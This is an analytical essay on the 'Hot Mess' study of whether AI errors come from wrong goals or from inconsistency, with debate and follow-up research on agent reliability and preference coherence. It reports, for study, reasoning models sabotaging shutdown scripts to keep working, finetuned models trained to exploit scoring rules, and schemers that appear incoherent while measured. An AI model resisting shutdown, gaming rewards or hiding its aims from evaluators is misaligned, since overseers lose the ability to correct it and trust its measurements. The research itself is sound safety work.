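A larger language model might be better at aiming for the right outcome, or better at steadily pursuing whatever outcome it aims for. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show which of these the extra size improves. To find out which improves sooner, Hägele and colleagues built a small artificial task in which the target is a known point and reaching it takes many steps.

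An optimizer is a procedure that repeatedly adjusts something to make a score as low as possible. Developers use optimizers to train neural networks. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that has developed its own optimization procedure, as the safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). Safety researchers worry that such a network might optimize for something other than what its developers trained it for. Hägele and colleagues taught small models to reproduce an optimizer's steps, which they describe as "essentially" training a mesa-optimizer.

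### The task

The optimizer's job is to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b)$$

Here $x$ is the current position, a list of four numbers, and $b$ is the position of the lowest point, where $f$ is zero. The matrix $A$ sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Hägele and colleagues chose a random $A$ with a condition number of 50, so the bowl curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest.

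A bowl like this resembles a long, narrow valley, where the steepest way down often points across the valley instead of along it. In a two-dimensional version with curvatures of 50 and 1, a point 1 unit from the bottom along the valley and 0.1 units to the side has a slope of 5 across the valley and 1 along it. A step straight downhill from there goes mostly sideways, so an optimizer has to get down the side before it can make much progress toward the bottom.

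The researchers used steepest descent, which always moves in the direction that lowers the function fastest, and fixed the length of every step at 0.005. They ran it from 20,000 random starting points around the minimum, for 4,096 steps each. This gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the step the optimizer took from there. They set aside a tenth of the runs to check the models' predictions.

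They then turned the pairs into text so that the models could learn them as a language model learns sentences. The vocabulary's twelve tokens are the ten digits and the plus and minus signs. They wrote each number as seven tokens: a sign, a digit for the power of ten, and five digits for the value. A pair has eight numbers, four for the position and four for the step, so it takes 56 tokens. The whole dataset has roughly 4.5 billion tokens.

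The models were transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The largest had less than 1% as many parameters as the smallest Qwen3 model in the benchmark experiments. The models were trained to predict the next token, always starting from a position that the real optimizer had reached.

This is a limited kind of mesa-optimizer. The optimizer's step depends only on its current position, so a model can imitate it by learning which step belongs to each position. The training text doesn't include the function's value or the location of its minimum. A model that learned the steps perfectly would reach the minimum from anywhere in the region it was trained on, but it wouldn't need to represent the minimum as a goal or compare possible steps.

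### Running on the model's own output

The researchers tested each model from 4,096 starting positions and let it take 2,048 steps from each. The software added the model's predicted step to the current position, converted the result back into tokens and gave it to the model for the next prediction. The real optimizer no longer supplied positions, so a model that took a bad step had to continue from where that step left it.

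Small errors can add up under these conditions. Suppose each step drifts sideways by 1% of its length, always in the same direction. Without correction, the model would be about 0.1 units, or 20 step lengths, off course after 2,048 steps. If the direction of the drift were random at each step, the errors would mostly cancel, and the model would typically end up less than half a step length off course.

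In this task, however, a model can recover from a mistake. Steepest descent leads to the bottom from any position, so a model that has drifted will still get there if it takes the right steps from its new position. The serious errors come from regions where the model's steps are consistently poor or that the training runs rarely visited. A model can also get stuck in a loop. Each step depends only on the current position, and the researchers had the models always choose the most probable token, so a model that returns to exactly the same position will repeat the same steps until the run ends.

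Language-model agents face a similar problem, because each action changes the situation in which they choose the next one. But unlike the small models, which saw only their current position, an agent can usually reread what it has done and may notice that something went wrong.

### The results

Error in next-token prediction fell as the models grew, following a clear power law. The larger models also followed the real optimizer's path for longer when they ran on their own output, and in the example the researchers plotted, the largest model followed it almost perfectly.

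Hägele and colleagues measured bias and variance from where the models' runs ended relative to the minimum. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. This trend was much clearer than in the language models, where error-incoherence rose with size only weakly and only on the hardest questions.

Error-incoherence also rose during a run for models of every size. The smaller models leveled off at a lower value than the larger ones, after a "tipping point" at which they could no longer follow the right path. According to the researchers, these models then stagnated, which reduced their variance.

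The researchers conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to sustain a long, coherent series of actions. If that also holds for much more capable systems, they will tend to pursue the correct objective, but unreliably. The conclusion assumes that bias in this experiment reflects a wrong objective and that variance reflects unreliable pursuit.

### What variance means in this experiment

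Elsewhere in the study, variance measures how much a model's results differ when it attempts the same task repeatedly. That definition can't apply here, because a model that always chooses the most probable token will take the same path every time it starts from the same position. Its variance between attempts would be zero, and so would its error-incoherence.

The variance therefore appears to come from the different starting positions. The paper gives no formula for this experiment, but its description fits the following split, where $x_T$ is the position after the last step, $\bar x_T$ is the average of those positions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over starting positions:

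$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_T-b\|_A^2=\underbrace{\|\bar x_T-b\|_A^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_T-\bar x_T\|_A^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The subscript $A$ means that distances are weighted more heavily in directions where the bowl is steeper, with $\|v\|_A^2=v^\top A\,v$. The total error on the left is twice the average value of $f$ at the end of the runs.

Comparing different starting positions is a reasonable way to look for goal-directed behavior, because a system that pursues a goal should reach the same outcome from many different situations. If it ends up somewhere different each time, it probably has no stable target. This measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of coherence than one based on asking a model the same exam question thirty times.

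But it works well only if the runs have had time to finish. Until then, the variance includes differences in how far each run still has to go. For example, an optimizer might move straight toward a target, without mistakes, in two runs that start 4 and 6 units away on the same side.

| Distance traveled | Distances left | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
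| 0 | 4 and 6 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Both runs take steps of the same length, so the gap between them stays constant while their average moves toward the target. Error-incoherence rises from 0.04 to 0.50, even though every step is correct.

The table can also represent models of different sizes. Suppose one model gets stuck after moving 3 units in the right direction and a better one after 4. The better model ends with less bias and the same variance, so its error-incoherence is higher even though it is no less reliable.

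Something like this may explain part of the researchers' results, though how much depends on where the test runs began. If the starting positions had surrounded the target evenly, their average would have been almost on the target, so error-incoherence would have started close to 1 and could not have risen much. The reported rise therefore suggests that the starting positions were off-center, as in the table, if this is how the researchers calculated the variance.

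Even a perfect imitation of the optimizer would end with high error-incoherence, because an optimizer that takes steps of a fixed length can't settle at the lowest point. From 0.002 units away, it will step past the lowest point to 0.003 units on the other side, then step back, and so on until the run ends. If half the runs end at each position, their average is only 0.0005 units from the lowest point, and variance accounts for about 96% of the small remaining error.

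The fixed step length keeps the variance from falling below a certain amount, but the bias can fall almost to zero. So the better a model imitates this optimizer, the more of its remaining error will be variance, provided the runs are long enough to reach the bottom. The results don't show how close the largest models came to this limit. Repeating the test with steps that shrink near the bottom would remove the problem, and plotting the optimizer's bias and variance beside the models' would show how much it matters.

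The measure can also count a consistent fault as variance. Suppose a model always stops 1 unit short of the target and approaches from the left and the right equally often. Its average final position is on the target, so its bias is zero and its error-incoherence is 1, even though it makes the same mistake every time and one simple correction would fix it.

### Lack of ability or a wrong goal

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected to the study's treatment of bias as a sign of misalignment. The small models in this experiment had large biases because they weren't good enough at imitating the optimizer. He wrote that they were "clearly not misaligned in the propensity sense", meaning that they had no inclination toward a different outcome. He concluded that the experiment provides "approximately no evidence" about superintelligent AI.

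Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing. He replied that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and that a lack of ability could cause such a tendency. He wondered whether RobertM had meant "intention" instead.

His confusion is understandable if one looks only at where the runs end. If a small model's faulty steps lead it to the same wrong spot from many starting positions, its final positions look the same as those of a model that was trying to reach that spot.

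The distinction matters for predicting how bias will change as models become more capable. Bias from a lack of ability should shrink as ability grows, as it did in the experiment, but bias from a wrong goal need not, because a more capable system may pursue that goal more effectively. This is why the paperclip maximizer is dangerous. The fast fall in bias therefore shows that larger models became better at reaching the target, but not that a model with a wrong goal would lose that goal as it grew.

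The experiment also gave the models little opportunity to learn a wrong goal. Every training run headed for the same minimum, and no other target would have fit the training data equally well. The researchers judged the models by their distance from that minimum and describe the setting as having "a single objective".

David Johnston mentioned an earlier experiment in which this did happen. An agent playing a two-dimensional platform game learned to move right instead of going for a coin. Johnston noted that the agent failed consistently, so its error-incoherence would be low.

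An optimizer experiment could include a similar ambiguity. For example, every training run could end at a marker placed at the function's lowest point, and the test could then move the marker elsewhere. Models of different sizes might reliably head for the marker, reliably head for the lowest point, or wander. This would test more directly whether models learn the right target before they learn to pursue one reliably.

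Sohl-Dickstein has an answer to part of this objection. When RobertM linked to an argument that training pushes models toward becoming good optimizers, Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model with no training error left would be a perfect optimizer, but would also be perfectly aligned with its training goal. He is concerned with which errors remain before a model reaches that point, and he thinks how fast bias and variance fall relative to each other is evidence about that.

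This is a fair reason to study imperfect models. But zero error in training guarantees the right behavior only in situations like those in training. The agent in the platform game could do well as long as going right also led to the coin, so its training score alone wouldn't show whether it had learned to go right or to get the coin.

Johnston thought RobertM had dismissed the experiment without engaging with its main result. Johnston was unsure whether the experiment was a good test of what models learn first, but he thought the faster fall in bias was broadly evidence that they learn the right targets first. He was unsure how strong that evidence is.

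Johnston starts from a common worry in AI safety, that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Such a model would be very capable of achieving goals in general, but its own goals would be poorly determined. He expects its failures to be consistent, because a capable system that knows the best way to reach its goal has little reason to act differently each time, except where randomness is the best strategy. A model that fails mostly through variance is therefore some evidence against this worry.

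RobertM replied that he expected both bias and variance to fall as models improve, but wasn't confident about which would fall faster. He thought either result was compatible with a scheming model that looks friendly but "incoherent" while researchers are measuring it. Johnston answered that there are reasons to expect low variance from schemers but not from models that merely make mistakes, so the measurement should still shift people's estimates a little. But he thought a well-calibrated account of the whole study would call it "extremely weak evidence" that very capable systems will tend to fail through confusion rather than scheming.

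That seems about right for a conventional measurement of variance, but the optimizer experiment deserves less weight than Johnston gave it. He assumes that high variance means a model pursues its target unreliably. If the variance comes from different starting positions, it may partly result from unfinished runs and the optimizer's fixed step length, neither of which shows whether a model has a stable goal.

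Sohl-Dickstein also defended using such small models to predict the behavior of much more capable ones. He pointed out that scaling laws for prediction error often hold "from toy systems all the way up to intelligent models", and said he trusts measured relationships between kinds of error more than thought experiments.

The smooth power law for next-token prediction fits his point. But the same models behaved less smoothly when they ran on their own output, and the smaller ones followed the path for a while and then strayed from it. A scaling law for prediction error doesn't by itself show how bias and variance will change over a long series of actions. The experiment also can't show whether the gap between the two trends would persist on other tasks or in larger models, because it tested sizes spanning a factor of about 100 on a single four-dimensional problem.

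## Attempts to make errors more consistent

The link between long attempts and inconsistent errors is only a correlation, but Hägele and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one they varied how much reasoning they allowed a model, and in the other how many of its answers they combined. The questions stayed the same, so any difference in the errors beyond chance must come from these changes.

### Larger reasoning budgets

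A reasoning budget controls roughly how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have low, medium and high settings. For Claude Sonnet 4, the user chooses a number of tokens, and the researchers tried five values from about 1,000 to 16,000.

Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA. They also slightly lowered error-incoherence for o3-mini and o4-mini, but not for Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between a model's naturally shorter and longer attempts at the same question, and it appeared in only two models, both from the same company.

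These results can both be true because they come from different comparisons. A larger reasoning budget changes all of a model's attempts and goes with slightly more consistency. The natural comparison picks out the attempts that happened to run long, which are less consistent. Similarly, giving a class an extra hour for an exam may improve everyone's answers, even if the students who spend longest on a question are often the ones who are stuck.

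Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to one question in ten. On the other nine it runs into trouble in a fifth of its attempts, which then take three times as long and go wrong 40% of the time. Under KL, its error-incoherence is 0 for short attempts and about 0.78 for long ones. Now suppose a larger budget makes every attempt half as long again but halves the failures in troubled attempts. Long attempts are still far less consistent than short ones, but the value for all attempts together falls from 0.42 to 0.26. (In the study, long attempts were about as accurate as short ones, so the real pattern is less simple.)

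*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer reasoning can justify more answer options. If length alone had this effect, a larger reasoning budget should have made answers more scattered, but the two OpenAI models' errors became slightly more consistent. Length may still have the suggested effect, though something else that comes with a larger budget would have to outweigh it.

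Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger reasoning budgets are better at backtracking and correcting mistakes, but they can't check this because the companies don't publish how the budgets work. The budget setting may change more than the length of the reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of the setting rather than of length alone.

Hägele and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues forced models to reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" into their reasoning, and found that the models' outputs varied more. The insertion may cause a model to reconsider a well-supported answer, whereas a larger reasoning budget lets the model choose where to use the extra tokens.

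Later evidence on reasoning budgets is less encouraging. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran three reasoning models ten times at each of several effort settings. Higher settings used more tokens but did not reliably improve scores or reduce the variation between runs. They measured variation in whole-benchmark scores, where swings on individual questions partly cancel, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one in the "Hot Mess" study.

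### Counting "Wait"

The researchers also looked for signs of self-correction in Qwen3, whose reasoning they could read in full. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they recheck a step, so the researchers divided the number of times the word appeared by the length of the reasoning, then sorted questions by this ratio.

On GPQA, the researchers found no clear relationship between the frequency of "Wait" and error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence rose with the frequency of "Wait" at every model size, which the researchers thought might reflect overcautious self-review. A decrease would have supported the idea that self-correction makes errors more consistent.

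This analysis is another correlation, so it can't settle the question. Models may write "Wait" more often when a question is hard, and the word can appear whether the recheck fixes a mistake or introduces one. Hägele and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues, who found that removing failed lines of reasoning improved accuracy. This suggests that models recovered poorly from their own false starts.

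### Averaging several answers

Ensembling, which combines several samples into one answer, is a more direct way to reduce variance. The researchers collected 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question. Each sample gave a probability for every option, and an ensemble of size $E$ averaged the probabilities from $E$ samples. They treated each ensemble as a single attempt and compared ten ensembles of the same size. These ten shared no samples, so each could contain at most 32.

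If the samples are independent, their deviations from the average partly cancel, and the variance of an ensemble is the original variance $V$ divided by $E$. Averaging doesn't change the expected answer, so the squared bias $B$ stays the same. The ratio becomes

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{V/E}{B+V/E}=\frac{V}{V+E\,B}$$

For a model with a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.4, this gives:

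| Samples in the ensemble | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 | 0.06 |

However many samples the ensemble has, its error can't fall below 0.2.

The measurements matched this prediction under the Brier score, with variance falling as $1/E$ and bias staying constant. Under KL, bias fell slightly as ensembles grew. The researchers attribute this to the smoothing they applied to the probabilities, but KL bias would generally change with ensemble size even without it. Each ensemble takes the ordinary average of its samples' probabilities, while the KL formula takes a geometric average across ensembles, so the resulting average prediction depends on ensemble size.

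The fall in variance follows from arithmetic, so the experiment mainly confirms an expected result. But it also shows that a large part of o4-mini's error on GPQA could be removed without changing the model, which a correlation between length and error-incoherence couldn't have shown.

The table also shows why a lower ratio can be misleading. An ensemble of 32 has an error-incoherence close to 0, which the blog post compares to classic misalignment risk, but its consistent error is no larger than the single model's. Averaging lowered the ratio only by removing inconsistent error.

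Turning off random sampling should lower the ratio to 0 without improving anything, but in practice models still aren't fully repeatable. When Potatmitis and colleagues turned it off, scores varied between runs about as much as before, possibly because of how providers process many requests together.

### Voting

When the answers are letters, researchers usually take a majority vote instead. Unlike averaging, voting can change the bias, because it makes the model's usual answer more common, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, a vote among nine attempts will be right about 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right about 27% of the time.

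To fix a consistent mistake, a method has to make a different answer the model's usual one. *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) describes a method of combining solutions that aims to turn correct answers a model finds only occasionally into answers that it reliably gives in most trials. Success is measured by the share of problems on which more than half of the trials, typically 25 per problem, are correct. The method improved both this share and the average accuracy of a trial.

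Voting doesn't always make results steadier either. Potatmitis and colleagues compared ten reasoning strategies using GPT-4.1 Nano, and scores varied most between runs for the strategy that voted among several chains of reasoning. That strategy also had a lower average score than a single chain (0.23 versus 0.28). Voting normally helps, so something specific to this setup may have gone wrong.

Judging partial solutions more accurately had a clearer benefit. Some of the strategies search through partial solutions and use a model to judge which look promising. When Potatmitis and colleagues replaced that judgment with an exact calculation on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, average scores rose and varied less between runs. Correcting the instructions and the software that read the answers also raised average scores, but didn't change the variation between runs.

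### Agents and irreversible actions

Hägele and colleagues consider ensembling impractical for agents acting in the world because an agent's actions often can't be undone. Collecting 32 answers to an exam question does no harm, but if eight copies of an agent each try to make the same payment, they may make eight payments. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to reduce error-incoherence too.

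Ensembling remains possible where each attempt can start from a fresh copy of the environment, as in SWE-bench. Programs can't be averaged, so ensembling them means choosing one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between the share of tasks an agent solved at least once and the share it solved every time. A judge that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would achieve the higher figure, but a judge that can't recognize successful attempts would gain much less.

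Voting has helped agents less than it has helped models answering single questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on single questions. The paper's explanation is that an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong course, so several runs can reach the same wrong answer. Using only three votes may also have limited the gain. With two possible answers, three votes raise a 60% chance of being right only to about 65%.

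Checking for agreement was more useful for flagging likely errors. When the agent answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy on the tasks it answered rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but it answered only 54% to 62% of tasks. This check also can't catch an error that every run repeats, which happened on 5.5% to 10% of tasks. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, therefore separates cases where all attempts agree on the right verdict from those where they agree on a wrong one.

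On some tasks, repeated attempts do little to fix errors. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work with several stages. In one category, 11 of 13 agents didn't get every decision right in all three attempts on any task, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* found that failures in this category recurred from one attempt to the next, which the zero scores alone don't show, because an agent can score zero even if some of its attempts succeed.

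Agents haven't become much more reliable just by becoming more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released over about two years. Accuracy rose considerably, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly.

### Correcting an agent's course

Giving an agent better information seems more promising than counting votes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt ordinary computer tasks three times each. They tested clearer instructions and also let agents retry up to five times after a failure. Some agents were told only that they had failed, while others got feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs.

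| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Retry, told only of failure | Retry with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36% | 38% | 50% | 63% |

Average success rates also rose, so some of the improvement comes from agents solving more tasks rather than solving the same ones more consistently. But consistency improved too. Originally, 70% of Kimi's successful runs were on tasks it solved all three times, and retries with feedback raised that share to 87%. The share rose from 79% to 87% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 91% for Claude.

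These gains are probably larger than an agent would get in ordinary use. The simulated user had access to the evaluation results, but a real user may not know that a task has failed until much later. Retrying also only works if the failed attempt did no lasting damage.

Some of the original variation came from unclear instructions rather than disorder in the agent. If a request has two reasonable meanings and the scoring accepts only one, an agent that picks different meanings on different runs will look inconsistent. Clearer instructions remove this variation without changing the model.

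Forcing an agent to behave the same way each time was less effective. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned off random sampling, two smaller models solved more tasks in all three runs, but a small Qwen model solved fewer (17%, down from 22%). A plan based on earlier attempts helped GPT-5 and Kimi but at first made Claude less reliable. An agent may need some freedom to adapt when a page loads differently or a button moves.

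Small differences early in a task can also lead an agent to act very differently later. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications. It suggests saving checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier state after a bad decision. This would limit the damage from a mistake, but only in systems that can be restored.

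The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes two interventions to find out why an agent fails. The agent may lose track of an important instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. One intervention repeats the instruction just before the decision, and the other gives the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. If neither prevents the failure, the model's values may be the problem.

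Nobody has yet reported running this test on the study's data. The results would also need careful interpretation, because a reminder can both restore lost information and signal that someone considers the instruction important at that moment. That signal could change the behavior of an agent that had remembered the instruction but was ignoring it.

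## Tests of coherence by other methods

Graham and colleagues point out that unclear wording is a problem for research on coherence in general. A model with perfectly stable goals can still give conflicting answers if it reads an ambiguous question differently on different attempts, or if it is indifferent between the options and picks one arbitrarily. The amount of variation in a model's answers doesn't show whether ambiguity, indifference or incoherence caused it.

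Experiments on shutdown illustrate the problem of ambiguity. Researchers gave reasoning models a series of problems, told them to allow a shutdown, and found that the models would often sabotage the shutdown script so that they could keep working. This looks like self-preservation, but the resistance largely disappeared once other researchers made clear in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The models had apparently received two conflicting instructions and resolved the conflict differently on different attempts. (An agent that disables its off switch to finish a task can still do damage, so this explains the behavior without making it harmless.)

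### Contradictions on 175 clear questions

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that they judged to have only one reasonable reading and either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. One is from a user who has had four beers and wants to drive home. Another is about what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Models could reason first and answer in their own words. They could also answer that a question was unclear or that they had no preference, and doing so every time counted as consistent.

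Each model answered each question 20 times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the 20 answers, separating answers only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. The researchers measured the spread of a model's answers to a question as the entropy $H$ over these groups instead of over answer options. $H$ is in nats, and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. $H$ is 0 when all 20 answers take the same position, 0.20 (about 1.2 positions) when one answer differs from the rest, and 0.69 when the answers split evenly between two positions.

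The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic chat models averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

The researchers compared these with six narrowly finetuned models, versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on one kind of text, such as computer code with hidden security flaws. The finetuned models' spread was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. The one trained on insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions per question, and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was.

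Safety researchers use models like these as stand-ins for misaligned AI, and usually report how often the models give misaligned answers. That rate doesn't show whether a model has one stable bad aim. For example, an earlier study reported that one finetuned model had adopted an Adolf Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that this model was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. The training had apparently made Hitler come up in all sorts of contexts without giving the model a coherent identity.

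Models that researchers had deliberately misaligned turned out to be inconsistent, but narrow training is a likelier cause than misalignment, so this result may not support the hot mess theory. Models trained only on politically slanted answers to technical economics questions also became less consistent, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored their consistency. Bad goals that arise during broad training could be much more stable.

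Lost ability may also explain part of the result. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the insecure-code model scored 16 points below GPT-4.1, and a model trained to exploit scoring rules scored 20 points below it. A version of the second model with more reasoning in its training data scored 9 points below GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues can't separate incoherence from lost ability in these three models. The other finetuned models kept their mathematics scores but were still mostly less consistent than GPT-4.1, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation.

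The results depend heavily on the judge, so the researchers tested it. When they shuffled the answers and ran the judge again, it gave the same verdict 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position. A much smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the original judge's verdicts also 92% of the time. The original judge made no mistakes on 87 artificial sets with a known correct grouping, including some with one dissenting answer hidden among 20.

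A further check, using software that clusters texts by similarity, is less convincing. The software also split 95% of the sets that the judge had split, but it found an average of 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5, so it would probably have split most sets anyway.

The researchers also asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, for example neutrally, with the promise of a tip and with a threat. Every chat model took the same position across all three versions on at least 17 questions. When answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was between attempts at the same version, so the differences between versions were not the main cause.

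Graham and colleagues say they haven't proved frontier models coherent. They designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they acknowledge that the questions they consider clear-cut overlap with those developers train chat models to answer consistently. Most of the models also had reasoning turned off, and none worked as an agent, so the test leaves out the long attempts in which Hägele and colleagues found the least consistent errors. It also can't distinguish good goals from bad ones, because a model that said in all 20 answers that it would escape would get a perfect consistency score.

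### Preferences that fit a single scale

Another way to look for stable goals is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether one ranking explains its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models, which had to pick one outcome from each pair. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property.

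The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. In their statistical model, the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma$ is how much that utility fluctuates, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the researchers consider its preferences.

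The fit improved steadily as models grew. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility choice more than 60% of the time.

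These results count against Sohl-Dickstein's theory that smarter agents are less coherent in the ordinary sense, but they don't contradict the measurements of error-incoherence. If $x$ and $y$ have similar utilities, the formula allows a model to choose $x$ on 70% of attempts and $y$ on 30%. A model could therefore fit the formula perfectly even if its answers to many questions vary a lot between attempts.

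Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, probably because they learn from much of the same text. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a goal a model was not trained to pursue would differ between copies and over time, but if unintended preferences come from shared training data, different models might have some of them in common.

### Forced choices and improved options

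Requiring a choice can make an indifferent model look as if it has preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It favored some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose the middle every time on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle.

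GPT-4o may have been indifferent and picked countries because of weak associations with their names. But "no preference" is also the socially acceptable answer, and training may have taught the model to give it despite a slight preference. Khan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the unequal ratings are poor evidence of a goal that the model would pursue when it had other options.

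An indifferent model can still look coherent. If the same weak associations determine its choice every time, it will produce a stable ranking.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay coherent under controlled changes to the options. If a model prefers a plan that protects 100 species to some alternative, it should also prefer a plan that protects 200 to that alternative. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair.

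A model passed a comparison if improving the statement never made the model choose it less often. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. But when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent by this measure. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle size did best, and turning reasoning on helped every size.

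| Model, smallest to largest | Pass rate, reasoning off | Pass rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't always help. The pass rate of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on. Still, the GPT-5.4 results resemble Althoubi's finding that Qwen3 models' wrong answers matched more often when the models reasoned.

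A single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, even if the model's choices otherwise follow the right order. But a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning on, but the researchers describe its curves as notably flat, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to the improvements.

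The models weren't choosing at random, either. Knowing which version of a statement a model had seen helped predict choices the researchers had held back from the analysis. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to how desirable an option is, but not in a strictly ordered way.

The remaining inconsistencies may follow a pattern. Mazeika and colleagues' formula represents preferences as one ranking plus random noise. If so, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested, and no single ranking with independent noise could explain them. A model might instead have several fairly stable rankings and use different ones for different choices, which would make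 its preferences inconsistent overall but not merely random.

A model's preferences may fit one ranking well and still have little influence on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. But the models' stated preferences did not predict their behavior on real tasks, according to Graham and colleagues' summary. This matters for the paperclip maximizer, which is dangerous because its preference controls its actions.

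### Repeated runs by agents

Studies of agents measure behavior more directly, though they disagree about whether consistency improves with capability. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored outcome consistency as

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(2p_t-1)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$ and $T$ is the number of tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

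Outcome consistency remained low even in recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On Rabanser and colleagues' broader measure of consistency, which also covers an agent's actions and costs, smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is the formula for outcome consistency, which gives a perfect score to a small model that fails a task every time because it can't do it.

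*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a more recent comparison, found a large improvement in consistency. Two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, each tried three times to diagnose the root causes of each failure. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Sol's main advantage was therefore that it reliably solved cases Luna solved only sometimes.

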